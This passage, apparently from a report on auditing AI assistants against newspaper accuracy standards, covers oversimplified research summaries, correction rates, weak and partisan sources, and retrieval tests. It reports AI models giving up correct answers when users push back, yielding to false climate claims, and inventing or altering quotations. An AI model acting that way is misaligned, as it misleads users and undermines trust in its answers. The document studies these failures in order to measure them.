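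The writers knew which summaries came from ChatGPT and were judging a possible replacement for themselves. Eisenstadt's reason for using them as judges was that only someone who had read the paper would notice a missing detail, such as that the subjects were mice. That is a good reason to use informed judges, but not to tell them who wrote each summary. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* shows that judges can be both informed and blinded. Its eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of hospital summaries without knowing which were AI-generated. They rated the AI versions as more concise and less complete, with no clear difference in correctness.

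Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, and colleagues tested a more ordinary newsroom task, summarizing records of local government meetings, in *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). Four chatbots wrote summaries of about 200 and about 500 words, five times for each prompt. At 200 words, every chatbot except Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the human summaries, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. At 500 words, the chatbots included only about half the facts in the human summaries and hallucinated more.

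The people spent three to four hours on each long summary, and the chatbots spent about a minute. A reporter who has half a day for the whole story can't spend four hours on a summary, so the human summaries here set a higher standard than reporters on deadline could usually meet.

### What replaces the deadline

A length limit seems the obvious substitute. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, changed only the general instructions given to a model and found that asking for concise answers made models worse at resisting misinformation. It suggests that brevity removes the explanation a model needs to reject a false claim. For example, a simple "no" is rarely enough when someone has asked why vaccines cause autism.

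Length explains less when the task is to summarize. Belem and colleagues compared rewrites of matching length and found that shortening did not fully account for the changes in certainty. In the New York University test, allowing more words made the results worse, so a chatbot given another 300 words may still leave out the missing condition.

An assistant's closest equivalent to a journalist's time is computing time. Many models can write out their working before they answer, and companies can set how much of this "reasoning effort" a model uses. More effort costs money and makes the user wait. ChatGPT Plus had no such reasoning in the Science test. Peters and Chin-Yee tried a crude substitute by telling models to take a deep breath and work step by step. This made no significant difference overall, but it may not have made the models do more work. A proper test would give one model the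 same abstracts at low and high effort and change nothing else. Reliably detecting a fall in the share of broad summaries from 50% to 40% would take about 390 summaries at each setting.

Writers may also oversimplify because readers are impatient, or because they assume readers are. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek how best to report a significant finding with a medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare statement "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. Only 6% of the people chose it, while 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". DeepSeek's choices were closer to those of the people.

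Press officers may misjudge reporters in the same way. Sumner's team found that exaggerated press releases did not get significantly more coverage than careful ones. Releases with a caveat about a causal claim led to news stories 69% of the time, compared with 51% for those without, though few releases included such a caveat. Readers and reporters seem to tolerate caveats better than writers expect. People may still click on a different answer from the one they say they prefer in a survey.

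A model may also have learned the habit from the press. Belem and colleagues asked models to paraphrase scientific findings and to rewrite the same findings as newspaper reports. For Claude Haiku 4.5, changes in certainty rose from 48% in the paraphrases to 75% in the newspaper reports, and for a small Gemini model they rose from 60% to 75%. Both models adopted the phrasing of science journalism, such as saying that researchers "discovered" something. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' own voice and changed less. Only the request differed, so this is fairly direct evidence that writing in newspaper style causes some of the changes in certainty.

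It can't be the whole cause, because plain paraphrasing also changed the certainty of many claims. Training on human ratings may explain some of the rest. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which models began to prefer confident wording after such training, but that research covered answers to questions, not summaries. Belem and colleagues also checked whether models strengthened the claims they already agreed with, and found no meaningful link.

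An assistant may never see a study's qualifications, because many journal articles are behind paywalls and it may have only the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a language model to rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, articles were most cautious in the discussion section. Abstracts in machine learning may also be getting bolder. In *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of papers in the field, words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23% less common in abstracts after language models came into wide use. The researchers think AI-assisted writing could be responsible, though writing styles in a fast-growing field also change.

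Assistants can repeat exaggeration from a paper's abstract, much as newspapers repeat it from press releases. If an abstract overstates the findings, an assistant that summarizes it faithfully will pass any test that checks the summary against the abstract, but the user will still get an overconfident answer. An audit should therefore check at least some answers against the full paper.

### Which parts carry over

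The symptom of oversimplification clearly reappears in AI assistants, but its rate varies too much between models for a single figure to be useful. It is less clear that assistants are worse than newspapers. People did better than the models in both comparisons, but in one they were experts writing for other experts, and in the other they were reporters doing a different task. The Kirk case shows that the symptom of haste also occurs in assistants, but it doesn't establish much more.

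Journalists and AI assistants oversimplify for some of the same reasons. Models seem to have picked up some of the press's phrasing, and both reporters and assistants depend on summaries that already omit the conditions on a claim. But no one has shown that models drop conditions because they spend too little time reasoning. Until someone varies a model's reasoning effort and counts the conditions it omits, companies that offer slower answers as a cure won't know whether they help.

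Instructions that name the fault look more promising than the general request to avoid inaccuracies, which backfired in the earlier study. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. The share of claims changed in newspaper-style rewrites fell from 64% to 42%, and the remaining changes no longer clearly leaned towards greater certainty. A company using this instruction would still need to check the rewrites afterwards.

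Better press releases could help reporters and assistants, since both use them. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found that the share of press releases that exaggerated cause and effect fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the publicity around Sumner's study. Other things may have caused the fall, and the news stories did not improve significantly.

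Newsrooms guard against haste by waiting for confirmation, and AI assistants can follow nearly the same rule. An assistant can say that nobody knows yet and give the time of its latest source. Google already turns off its AI summaries for certain searches about breaking stories. The drawback is that a user who gets no answer may turn to social media, where they will find unconfirmed claims, such as the name of a suspect.

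## Testing whether errors are corrected and readers told

Waiting for confirmation will not prevent every mistake. After a newspaper prints one, somebody has to notice it, tell the paper and persuade an editor to print a correction, and the people who read the mistake then have to read the correction. Few errors go through all these steps. An assistant's errors can go uncorrected for similar reasons, but they can also disappear overnight without anyone telling users about them.

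### 23 corrections for 1,220 faulty stories

Maier checked how often ten of the American newspapers in his accuracy audit, including the Miami Herald and the Philadelphia Inquirer, corrected factual errors. Slate reported in August 2007 that news sources had found 2,615 such errors in 1,220 stories. The papers had corrected 23 of those stories, or 1.9%, and no paper had corrected more than 4.2% of its faulty stories.

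Journalists seem to think they do much better than this. In his account of the research, in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier cites surveys in which most American editors and reporters said that a correction "always" follows a detected error.

The 1.9% correction rate probably makes the newspapers look worse than they were because, as in the wider audit, most of the errors were small and only the news sources had judged what was wrong. The researcher doubted that a newspaper should correct every error. The share of misleading errors that were corrected would be a fairer measure. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* reports that corrections seemed more likely for egregious errors and front-page stories, but 23 corrections were too few to be sure.

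### Where corrections get lost

Maier's study can't measure how many errors go unnoticed, because every source was prompted by a questionnaire to look for them. Without that prompt, the chemist in the water story may never read the article, and most other readers would not know that the filter finding had a six-month condition.

Only about one in ten of the sources who found an error had told the newspaper. Many of those who hadn't thought the mistake was too trivial. Others expected a correction to do little good, or feared that the paper would retaliate.

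Complaining to the paper hardly helped. Of the 130 sources who said they had told the paper about an error, four (3%) got a correction. The other 19 corrections were for the 1,090 stories whose surveyed source had not complained, a rate of 1.7%. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance. Maier suggested that some sources may not have known whom to contact. The American Press Institute says that journalists who fear punishment for admitting errors may try to hide them. The Washington Post's ombudsman found hundreds of unanswered correction requests, a few of them several years old.

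News outlets can publish more corrections if they choose to. After National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy, its corrections page had nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years. The New York Times printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, after it had begun publishing a phone number and email address for complaints. A high number of corrections may therefore mean that an outlet looks hard for its mistakes, not that it makes more of them. An auditor judging how well a publication corrects itself should start from a list of known errors, as Maier did, and check what happened to each.

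A printed correction may still miss the people who need it. Most of the ten newspapers Maier studied put corrections in a fixed place near the front, but one put them beside the obituaries. Anyone who read the story on Tuesday and skipped Friday's paper would miss the correction wherever it was. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler tracked Americans' web browsing around the 2016 election and found that fact checks almost never reached the people who had read the false stories. Those fact checks came from other websites, so a publisher's correction attached to the original story might be better at reaching people who return to it.

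Even people who see a correction may keep using the false claim. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint and gas when explaining the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It was weaker when the correction supplied another cause, such as arson, apparently because people dislike a gap in the story. Corrections still help on average, according to the research News Co/Lab described, but a notice that only withdraws a claim will probably help less than one that also gives the right information.

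Because a correction has to survive every step, the losses multiply. Suppose that someone notices half of a newspaper's misleading errors, that one error in ten of those leads to a complaint, that the paper prints a correction for three complaints in ten, and that one in five of the original readers sees it. All these numbers are invented. A misled reader's chance of seeing a correction is then

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

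If the paper printed every correction it was asked for, the chance of an error being corrected would rise to 1%. If every error that someone noticed led to a complaint, it would rise to 3%. Making it easy to complain could therefore do more than making editors more willing to print corrections, though the paper would need to do both to reach even 10%.

### Four ways to correct an assistant

An assistant's mistakes are harder to notice than a news outlet's, because a parent who asks about filters doesn't know the answer and a chemist who could spot the error never sees the reply. Answers can also vary with what the chatbot knows about the person asking, as The Nerve noted in its report on an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness.

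If someone does find the mistake, "correcting" it could mean four different things. Suppose that in June 1,000 parents ask about filters, and the assistant tells all of them that filters halve nitrate, without mentioning the six-month limit. The results in the table are invented.

| Correction | Who can benefit | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Within the conversation | A parent who challenges the answer | 100 of June's 1,000 parents challenge it, and 60 of them get the right answer |
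| In the pages the assistant retrieves | Later users whose answers draw on the corrected page | 700 of July's 1,000 parents get the right answer |
| In the model, through an update | Later users, even when the assistant doesn't search | 950 of October's 1,000 parents get the right answer |
| By a message to earlier users | People who already received the wrong answer | The company can trace 750 of the other 940 June parents, and 375 read the message |

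Correcting the assistant's answers helps people who ask later much more than correcting the newspaper's online story, because few people read an old story about nitrate, while parents will keep asking the assistant about filters. One corrected page or one model update can improve thousands of answers, and parents benefit without having to know about the error.

June's parents gain nothing from either change unless they ask again. A message would reduce the number who go on believing that an old filter works from 940 to 565. Companies that store conversations could in principle find the people who received a particular wrong answer, whereas a newspaper publisher can't trace the people who bought a copy at a newsstand. A search found no published test of whether any assistant sends such messages. The other three kinds of correction are easier to test from outside.

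### When a user objects

If a parent replies "Are you sure?", the assistant may fix a wrong answer or abandon a right one. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) provides a simple way to weigh these two outcomes. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers the model gives up when challenged, and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects. The change in accuracy after a challenge is

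(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

The first part is the gain from wrong answers that become right, and the second is the loss from right answers that become wrong. They cancel out at the break-even accuracy, *a* = *c*/(*c* + *k*). If a model starts out more accurate than that, challenging all its answers lowers its accuracy.

*Room to Reconsider* reports that reply length decides whether models correct themselves or give in when challenged. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that could write full replies, was right on 85.9% of questions in one test. Challenges made it more accurate because it started below its break-even point of 93.2%, above which they would have lowered its accuracy. OLMo-2 7B, another small model that could write full replies, was right on 76.6% of questions, above its break-even point of 74.2%. Challenges lowered its accuracy by an estimated 1.2 points, although the true effect could have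 been a small gain. This was the only test with full replies in which the estimate was negative.

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested two even smaller models on trivia questions and found far worse results. When challenged, the models replaced 42% and 43% of their right answers with wrong ones and fixed only about 13% of their wrong answers. By the same formula, their break-even accuracy is just under a quarter, so challenging every answer would make sense only if a model was wrong more than three quarters of the time.

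Larger models also give in when users disagree with them. *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report by UNESCO and University College London, tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). The models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly but frequently abandoned established science when a user disagreed, Kitson (2026) reported in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) adds that all 15 models challenged in this way eventually gave in.

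At 90% accuracy, challenging a model's answers helps on average only if the model corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it gives up right ones. These models seem unlikely to meet that demanding standard. But "eventually" doesn't specify how much pressure they needed. A model that gives in on the fifth attempt is less dangerous than one that gives in on the first, since most users presumably don't argue for that long. The small models in Cheon's study did not retreat from the consensus on climate when a user expressed doubt in a single question, but doubting a subject is different from telling a model that its answer is wrong.

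A test that only counts abandoned right answers would give full marks to a model that never changes its mind. *Certainty robustness* (2026), a benchmark built around the question "Are you sure?", therefore also measures whether models recover from mistakes. An auditor can go further by varying what the user offers as a reason:

1. Ask a few hundred questions with known answers, and separate the right replies from the wrong ones.
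2. Challenge some replies with bare doubt, some with a false claim, and some with a passage from a reliable source that gives the right answer.
3. Record how often the assistant keeps its right answers and corrects its wrong ones under each kind of challenge.

A good assistant should fix nearly all its mistakes when shown the passage, and should seldom drop a right answer just because someone doubts it. The auditor should try several wordings, because models can respond to them differently. In Aamir and Bin Adil's test, "Are you sure?" changed one model's right answers more often than an emotional appeal did, while the emotional appeal changed the other model's more often. Models also drop right answers they gave with high confidence. *Room to Reconsider* found that its two models dropped 11% and 13% of the right answers to which they had given at least 90% confidence.

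The user also has to notice the correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond to users' false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. When the models disagreed, they tended to do so indirectly and mix in agreement, especially in Hindi and Yoruba. An experiment with 300 people suggested that such ambiguous replies may fail to correct false beliefs. The models were correcting users rather than themselves, but an assistant that obscures its own correction with reassurance could well have the same problem.

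Newspapers tend to leave a mistake in place by ignoring a valid correction, such as the chemist's, while assistants tend to accept false corrections. An assistant that gives in to a parent's mistaken belief replaces a right answer with an error that only that parent sees.

### Before and after a fact check

In August 2026, Full Fact published an analysis of corrections to the pages an assistant retrieves. Starting in February, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim shortly before publishing a fact check of it. They asked again after publication, hoping the models would use the new article.

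Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Its published list has 33 entries from before the articles appeared and six from after, and some entries cover several models. Many of the errors involved pictures or videos. For instance, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. The analysis doesn't give the total number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate from these counts.

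Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture quickly corrected itself once the fact check was online. In other cases, Grok and a Gemini model switched to the right answer and cited Full Fact's article, which is good evidence that the article caused the change. However, two Gemini models still treated an AI-generated picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, as real. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then said incorrectly that he was not the mayor of New York.

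Five of the 33 false claims or misidentified images appear again in the list of later mistakes. The other 28 were not necessarily fixed, since Full Fact doesn't say that it repeated every question to every model. Chance could also account for some of the apparent corrections. If an assistant gives a wrong answer at random half the time, half its wrong answers will become right on a second attempt even if no one publishes anything. Asking each question about 25 times before publication and 25 times after would reliably detect a fall in wrong answers from 60% to 20%. Repeating a few similar questions that no new article addressed would show how much the answers change without one.

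OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the interface for software developers, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and reported that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when staff retested them. But Google retested them after Full Fact had got in touch, when the fact checks were already online, so its result is not evidence that the website would have given the right answers to someone who asked on the first day.

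### When a paper is retracted

A scientific journal retracts an article when its findings are no longer reliable. The original usually stays online with a notice attached, but thousands of other pages may still describe its findings as true. When a language model is trained on all this text, the claim appears in its training data far more often than the retraction.

In 2025, Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 widely shared papers that were retracted or had other serious problems, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or the relevant error. The researchers also asked the model whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and about two thirds of the replies were positive.

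Asking how good a paper is may not prompt a model to account for retractions, and GPT-4o mini is a small, old model. An assistant with search could look up the retraction notice. To test whether it does, an auditor could ask about the subject of a retracted paper without naming the paper, then check whether the answer relies on the paper and mentions the retraction. A second test would name the paper and ask whether it is still reliable. An assistant that passes only the second test can identify the retraction but doesn't apply it when answering questions about the subject, much as participants in the warehouse experiment remembered the correction and still blamed the paint.

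### The same questions every day

Answers also change because the company changes the model, its instructions or its search system. The best public evidence of how answers vary over time comes from a benchmark Full Fact published in October 2026. Its 22 daily questions produced about 1,540 answers per chatbot over ten weeks, if none were missing. The charity's staff scored the answers on factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions.

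Testing both timeliness and consistency is useful because the first rewards a chatbot for changing its answer and the second for keeping it. If a benefit payment goes up on a Monday, an ideal chatbot changes its answer that day and then keeps the new one. A chatbot that never changes its answer scores well on consistency but fails on timeliness. One that gives the new amount on Monday and the old one again on Tuesday fails on both.

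Full Fact found that chatbots gave some outdated answers and, in a handful of cases, clearly inconsistent ones. One model stopped giving a coherent answer. Outdated answers matter most when they concern people's rights or entitlements. The benchmark has only 22 questions, so it is better for showing how a particular answer changed over time than for estimating how often chatbots are out of date.

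Outsiders usually can't tell whether an answer changed because the facts changed, the company fixed an error, or the wording varied by chance. Full Fact noted in its August analysis that it could not tell which model versions people were using in the apps or online. Nobody announced a new version when Grok's rating of the ethnic-interests claim jumped in November 2025.

An update can also make an assistant worse, as when GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than the model before it. An auditor should therefore keep one set of questions that the assistant once got wrong and another that it got right, and test it on both regularly. If a fix works, the assistant should get more of the first set right and still do as well on the second.

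### Who can see that there was an error

After a newspaper corrects a story, the printed copies still contain the original mistake and the date. The online record is less reliable. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that editors may add a correction at the bottom of the page but often make other changes without telling readers. Maier's Nieman Reports article describes news organisations "scrubbing" errors, so that an entire story can disappear without explanation. Still, any reader who saved a copy can prove what the story contained.

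When an assistant gives a wrong answer, the person who received it may have kept the conversation and the company may have a copy, but the public has no archive showing what the assistant told parents about filters in June. An outside organisation can build a partial archive by asking the same questions every day and saving the answers. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* promises to publish the results of its own tests in full, which would provide dated evidence, but only for the questions tested.

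### Do uncorrected errors carry over?

Like news readers, people who get a wrong answer from an assistant probably seldom find out, but no one has measured this directly. The equivalent of Maier's study would recruit several hundred users who agreed to share their conversations, find the misleading answers, and ask the users a month later what they believed and whether anyone had told them otherwise.

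Correction fails in both journalism and AI partly because newspapers and AI companies depend on outsiders to find errors, and most people who could help don't complain. The newspapers Maier studied also failed to act on most of the complaints they received, whereas an assistant may act on a complaint too readily because its training rewarded agreement.

Assistants can therefore use only part of the newspaper remedy. Correcting a story online also corrects some of the answers that draw on it, and Full Fact's before-and-after test suggests that this often works within days. A public corrections column would do much less, because few users would recognise their own conversation in it. Messaging the people who received the wrong answer looks more promising, and companies already hold much of the information needed to do this. They may hesitate for fear of losing users' trust, since readers who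 saw a news outlet's corrections trusted it less.

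## Testing for weak sources and false quotations

Correcting a news story online improves an assistant's answers only if the assistant uses that story. It may instead retrieve a press release, a campaign group's website or an old page on a related subject. Even when it retrieves the right page, it may put quotation marks around words that nobody on the page said.

In the invented county, an answer about filters might link to both the water authority's press release and the newspaper's story. The reporter took the filter finding from the press release, so the two links give only one source, the organisation that supplies the water. An auditor therefore has to check where the information came from as well as whether the links work.

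### News built from press releases

Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008), in *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, measured how much British news came from other people's text. They examined 2,207 domestic stories from five national newspapers and 402 radio and television reports, all from two weeks in 2006. For each, they looked for matching material in press releases and in wire copy, the finished reports that news agencies sell to other outlets.

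Sixty percent of the newspaper stories and 34% of the broadcast reports came wholly or mainly from this ready-made material. Nineteen percent of the newspaper stories and 17% of the broadcast reports came wholly or mainly from public relations material. The researchers could be confident that reporters had gathered everything themselves in only 12% of the newspaper stories.

Wire copy can be reliable, since an agency reporter may have checked the facts more carefully than the newspaper would have. A press release is riskier because its author has an interest in the story. The figure for press releases is probably too low, because the researchers could count only the material they could trace. The figures are also twenty years old.

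Lack of time seems to be part of the cause. The same research team estimated that national newspaper journalists were filling about three times as many pages as in the mid-1980s. Reporters also rely on officials, who are easy to reach and safe to quote.

In Maier's accuracy audit of American newspapers, sources complained of misquotation in 21% of stories. Outright invention is much rarer, as far as anyone knows. The best-known case is Jayson Blair of the New York Times. In 2003, his editors found problems in at least 36 of 73 of his stories. Blair had written that a soldier's family could see tobacco fields and cattle pastures from their porch, when there were none. The family noticed and joked about it, but didn't complain to the paper.

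### The Stanford audit

The test by Suzgun and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, gives the best evidence of how often chatbots find the right source for a news question. Its 2,100 questions from February 2026 came equally from six BBC services, which publish in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question was about a detail from that day's reporting, such as a number, a place or what somebody had said, and had five answer choices.

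Four of the six chatbots chose correctly more than 90% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 95.6%, just ahead of Grok 4 at 95%. Gemini 3 Pro was right on about 94% of the questions and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on about 90%, while GPT-5 scored 85% and the older GPT-4o mini 69%. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is better at this task.

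Users don't usually give an assistant five answers to choose from. On one day in April, the researchers asked questions both with and without the options. Average accuracy was 87% with the options and about 70% without them. Accuracy fell by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 points for GPT-4o mini, but the ranking stayed the same.

Most of the 1,497 wrong answers in the main test came from retrieval failures. In 39% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 33%, it had answered from a page on the same subject with different details. It had misread the right page in only 3%. Three language models classified the errors, and all three agreed on just over half of them, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the gap between retrieval failures (72%) and misreadings (3%) is too large for that to matter much.

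Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a typical mistake. BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10–12%, and answered 10%. Chatbots answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

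Other factors explain part of the Hindi gap. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, which were harder for chatbots in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have pushed the searches towards English pages.

A more serious objection is that the test counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the BBC's. The industry site's figure for sailors may be as good as the BBC's. In another case, an article gave the length of the India–Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, or about 4,020 kilometres, and the scoring counted the usual figure of 4,096 kilometres as an error. The 33% therefore measures how often a wrong answer came from a different source, and some of those answers would not have misled anyone. An auditor who wants to know whether an answer is true has to check more than the article that inspired the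 question.

Links were a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 98% of its answers and was right 85% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links in 85% and was right 94% of the time. Grok linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. The BBC tells AI companies not to use crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, on its site. If a company respects this request, its chatbot has to find another outlet's version of the story, which can be a weaker source for the user.

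### When the question contains a mistake

People often misremember the news they are asking about. Suzgun and colleagues imitated this by changing one fact in each of 100 questions about the United States and Canada. For example, the BBC had described nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe as six friends and three guides. The altered question asked who was in the group of six survivors. One option was six friends and three guides, which describes the nine dead and is too many people for a group of six. Another said there was not enough information to answer.

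The four chatbots in this test had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions. On the altered ones they scored between 19% and 70%.

| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Grok sometimes reached the right answer without noticing the mistake in the question, while Claude often noticed it but still chose a wrong option. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot that notices a mistake can tell the user, so the middle column may be the better guide to how useful it would be. GPT-5 did badly on both measures. It accepted the false premise 64% of the time, and a user who had confused the dead with the survivors would probably have come away more confused.

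Chatbots do better when somebody has already debunked the false premise. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment NPR ran with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. For each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. In July they put all 30 questions to six chatbots. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

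NPR also compared chatbots with search engines and found that the chatbots failed less often. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot's answer as a failure if it did not challenge the story at all. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links, and Microsoft Bing's summaries usually missed the falsehood. But including the Russian search engine Yandex among the four tested may have made search look worse than it is for most Americans. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links.

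Published fact checks probably explain much of the difference from the Stanford result. NewsGuard had publicly debunked each false story, whereas nobody publishes a correction of one user's faulty memory. In a working paper cited by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools were wrong more often where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

AI assistants can therefore still repeat new falsehoods. On October 20, 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated claims from the video, which had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

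### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

Political groups were imitating local newspapers before chatbots became popular. The Tow Center (2022), a journalism research group at Columbia University, described a network of more than 1,200 websites called Metric Media, which claimed to fill the gap left by shrinking local newsrooms. In 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from 167 sites run by Russia's allies that also posed as local newspapers. The chatbots repeated the stories in a third of their answers.

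In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of how often chatbots cite American partisan sites of this kind. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that seven chatbots gave 168 answers to election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of the answers, but told the user that a cited site was partisan in only one.

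Two of the sites, the Alaska Independent and the Alaska Navigator, covered Alaska's Senate race, and a reader could easily take them for ordinary local papers. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet with no connection to either, traced the first to a group called American Independent Media and the second to One Nation, which is aligned with the Republicans. When a chatbot attributes a claim to the Alaska Navigator, the user still doesn't know which group is behind it.

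Each chatbot gave only 24 answers. ChatGPT cited such sites most often, in 17 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 (29.2%). Copilot cited them in 13. The difference between ChatGPT and Grok is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between ChatGPT and Copilot could be. Left-leaning sites appeared three times as often as right-leaning ones, though NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period.

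NewsGuard built its questions around twelve sites it already suspected, so the 48.2% is not an estimate for election questions in general. Other tests gave very different results. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that nearly 99% of the sources chatbots cited had a credible rating. But its questions used claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already examined, and the chatbots cited PolitiFact most often. In Forum AI's election study, 90% of answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government, but that figure doesn't show how many had weak sources.

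A local election with little independent coverage is probably close to the worst case for weak sourcing. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes a Washington Post test of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, a voter guide that one man had built with AI. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude used voter guides from established nonprofits in the first round but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second, so an audit of sources can evidently go out of date between rounds of the same test.

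NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results because people who distrust the sources used by other companies' chatbots are its natural customers. In May, NewsGuard (2026) announced a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings of news sites inside ChatGPT and Gemini. In June, it launched its own news chatbot, which competes with the products it tests.

This is a reason to check NewsGuard's audit. Much of that is easy, since anyone with the saved answers can count the links and look for a disclosure. Choosing the questions and deciding which sites are partisan depend more on the company's judgement, though the Juneau Independent's reporting supports its choice of the two Alaskan sites. NewsGuard also took part in the NPR experiment, whose results were fairly good for chatbots.

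### Altered and invented quotations

A false quotation is worse than a weak source because the cited source doesn't contain it. In the BBC's first study of AI assistants, 13% of the quotations they sourced to BBC articles were either altered or absent from the article cited. The BBC had lifted its block on the assistants' crawlers for the test, so the assistants should have been able to read the originals.

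*News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) collects examples from the later EBU study. When the BBC asked why refuse workers in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity attributed one quotation to the Unite union and another to the city council, and put one of them under the heading "Key quotes". Neither quotation was in the source cited for it, and both appear to be invented.

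An assistant can also drop the attribution from a real statement. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot said that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's claim, and several economists had refuted it. A newspaper would make the same error by printing a press release's claim as fact.

The 13% is a share of quotations, while the 21% for American newspapers is a share of stories, so the two can't be compared directly. If each story contains three quotations and the errors are independent, errors in 21% of stories would mean errors in about 8% of quotations. That would be lower than the 13%, but three quotations per story is a guess.

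The standards differ too, since the newspapers' sources relied on memory, while the BBC relied on the cited article. Quoting accurately should also have been easier for the assistants, which had the text in their input and only needed to copy it, than for reporters, who have to write down spoken words. But many of the alterations probably occurred because a language model predicts a quotation the same way it predicts the rest of its answer, and nothing forces the quoted words to match the article.

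Some altered quotations come from the press. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling the tariffs a "stupid trade war", but he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do." Radio-Canada's journalist noted that several news outlets had already printed the shorter version, and thought ChatGPT had probably picked it up from them.

### Three checks on a citation

In March 2025 the Tow Center ran a simpler test, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. The tools still got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong. Several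 tools made up links or cited copies of the article. Paid versions gave confident wrong answers more often than free ones.

Companies have since replaced those products, so the percentages are out of date. The test also covered only whether a tool could identify an article. An auditor in late 2026 should make three checks on each claim that has a link.

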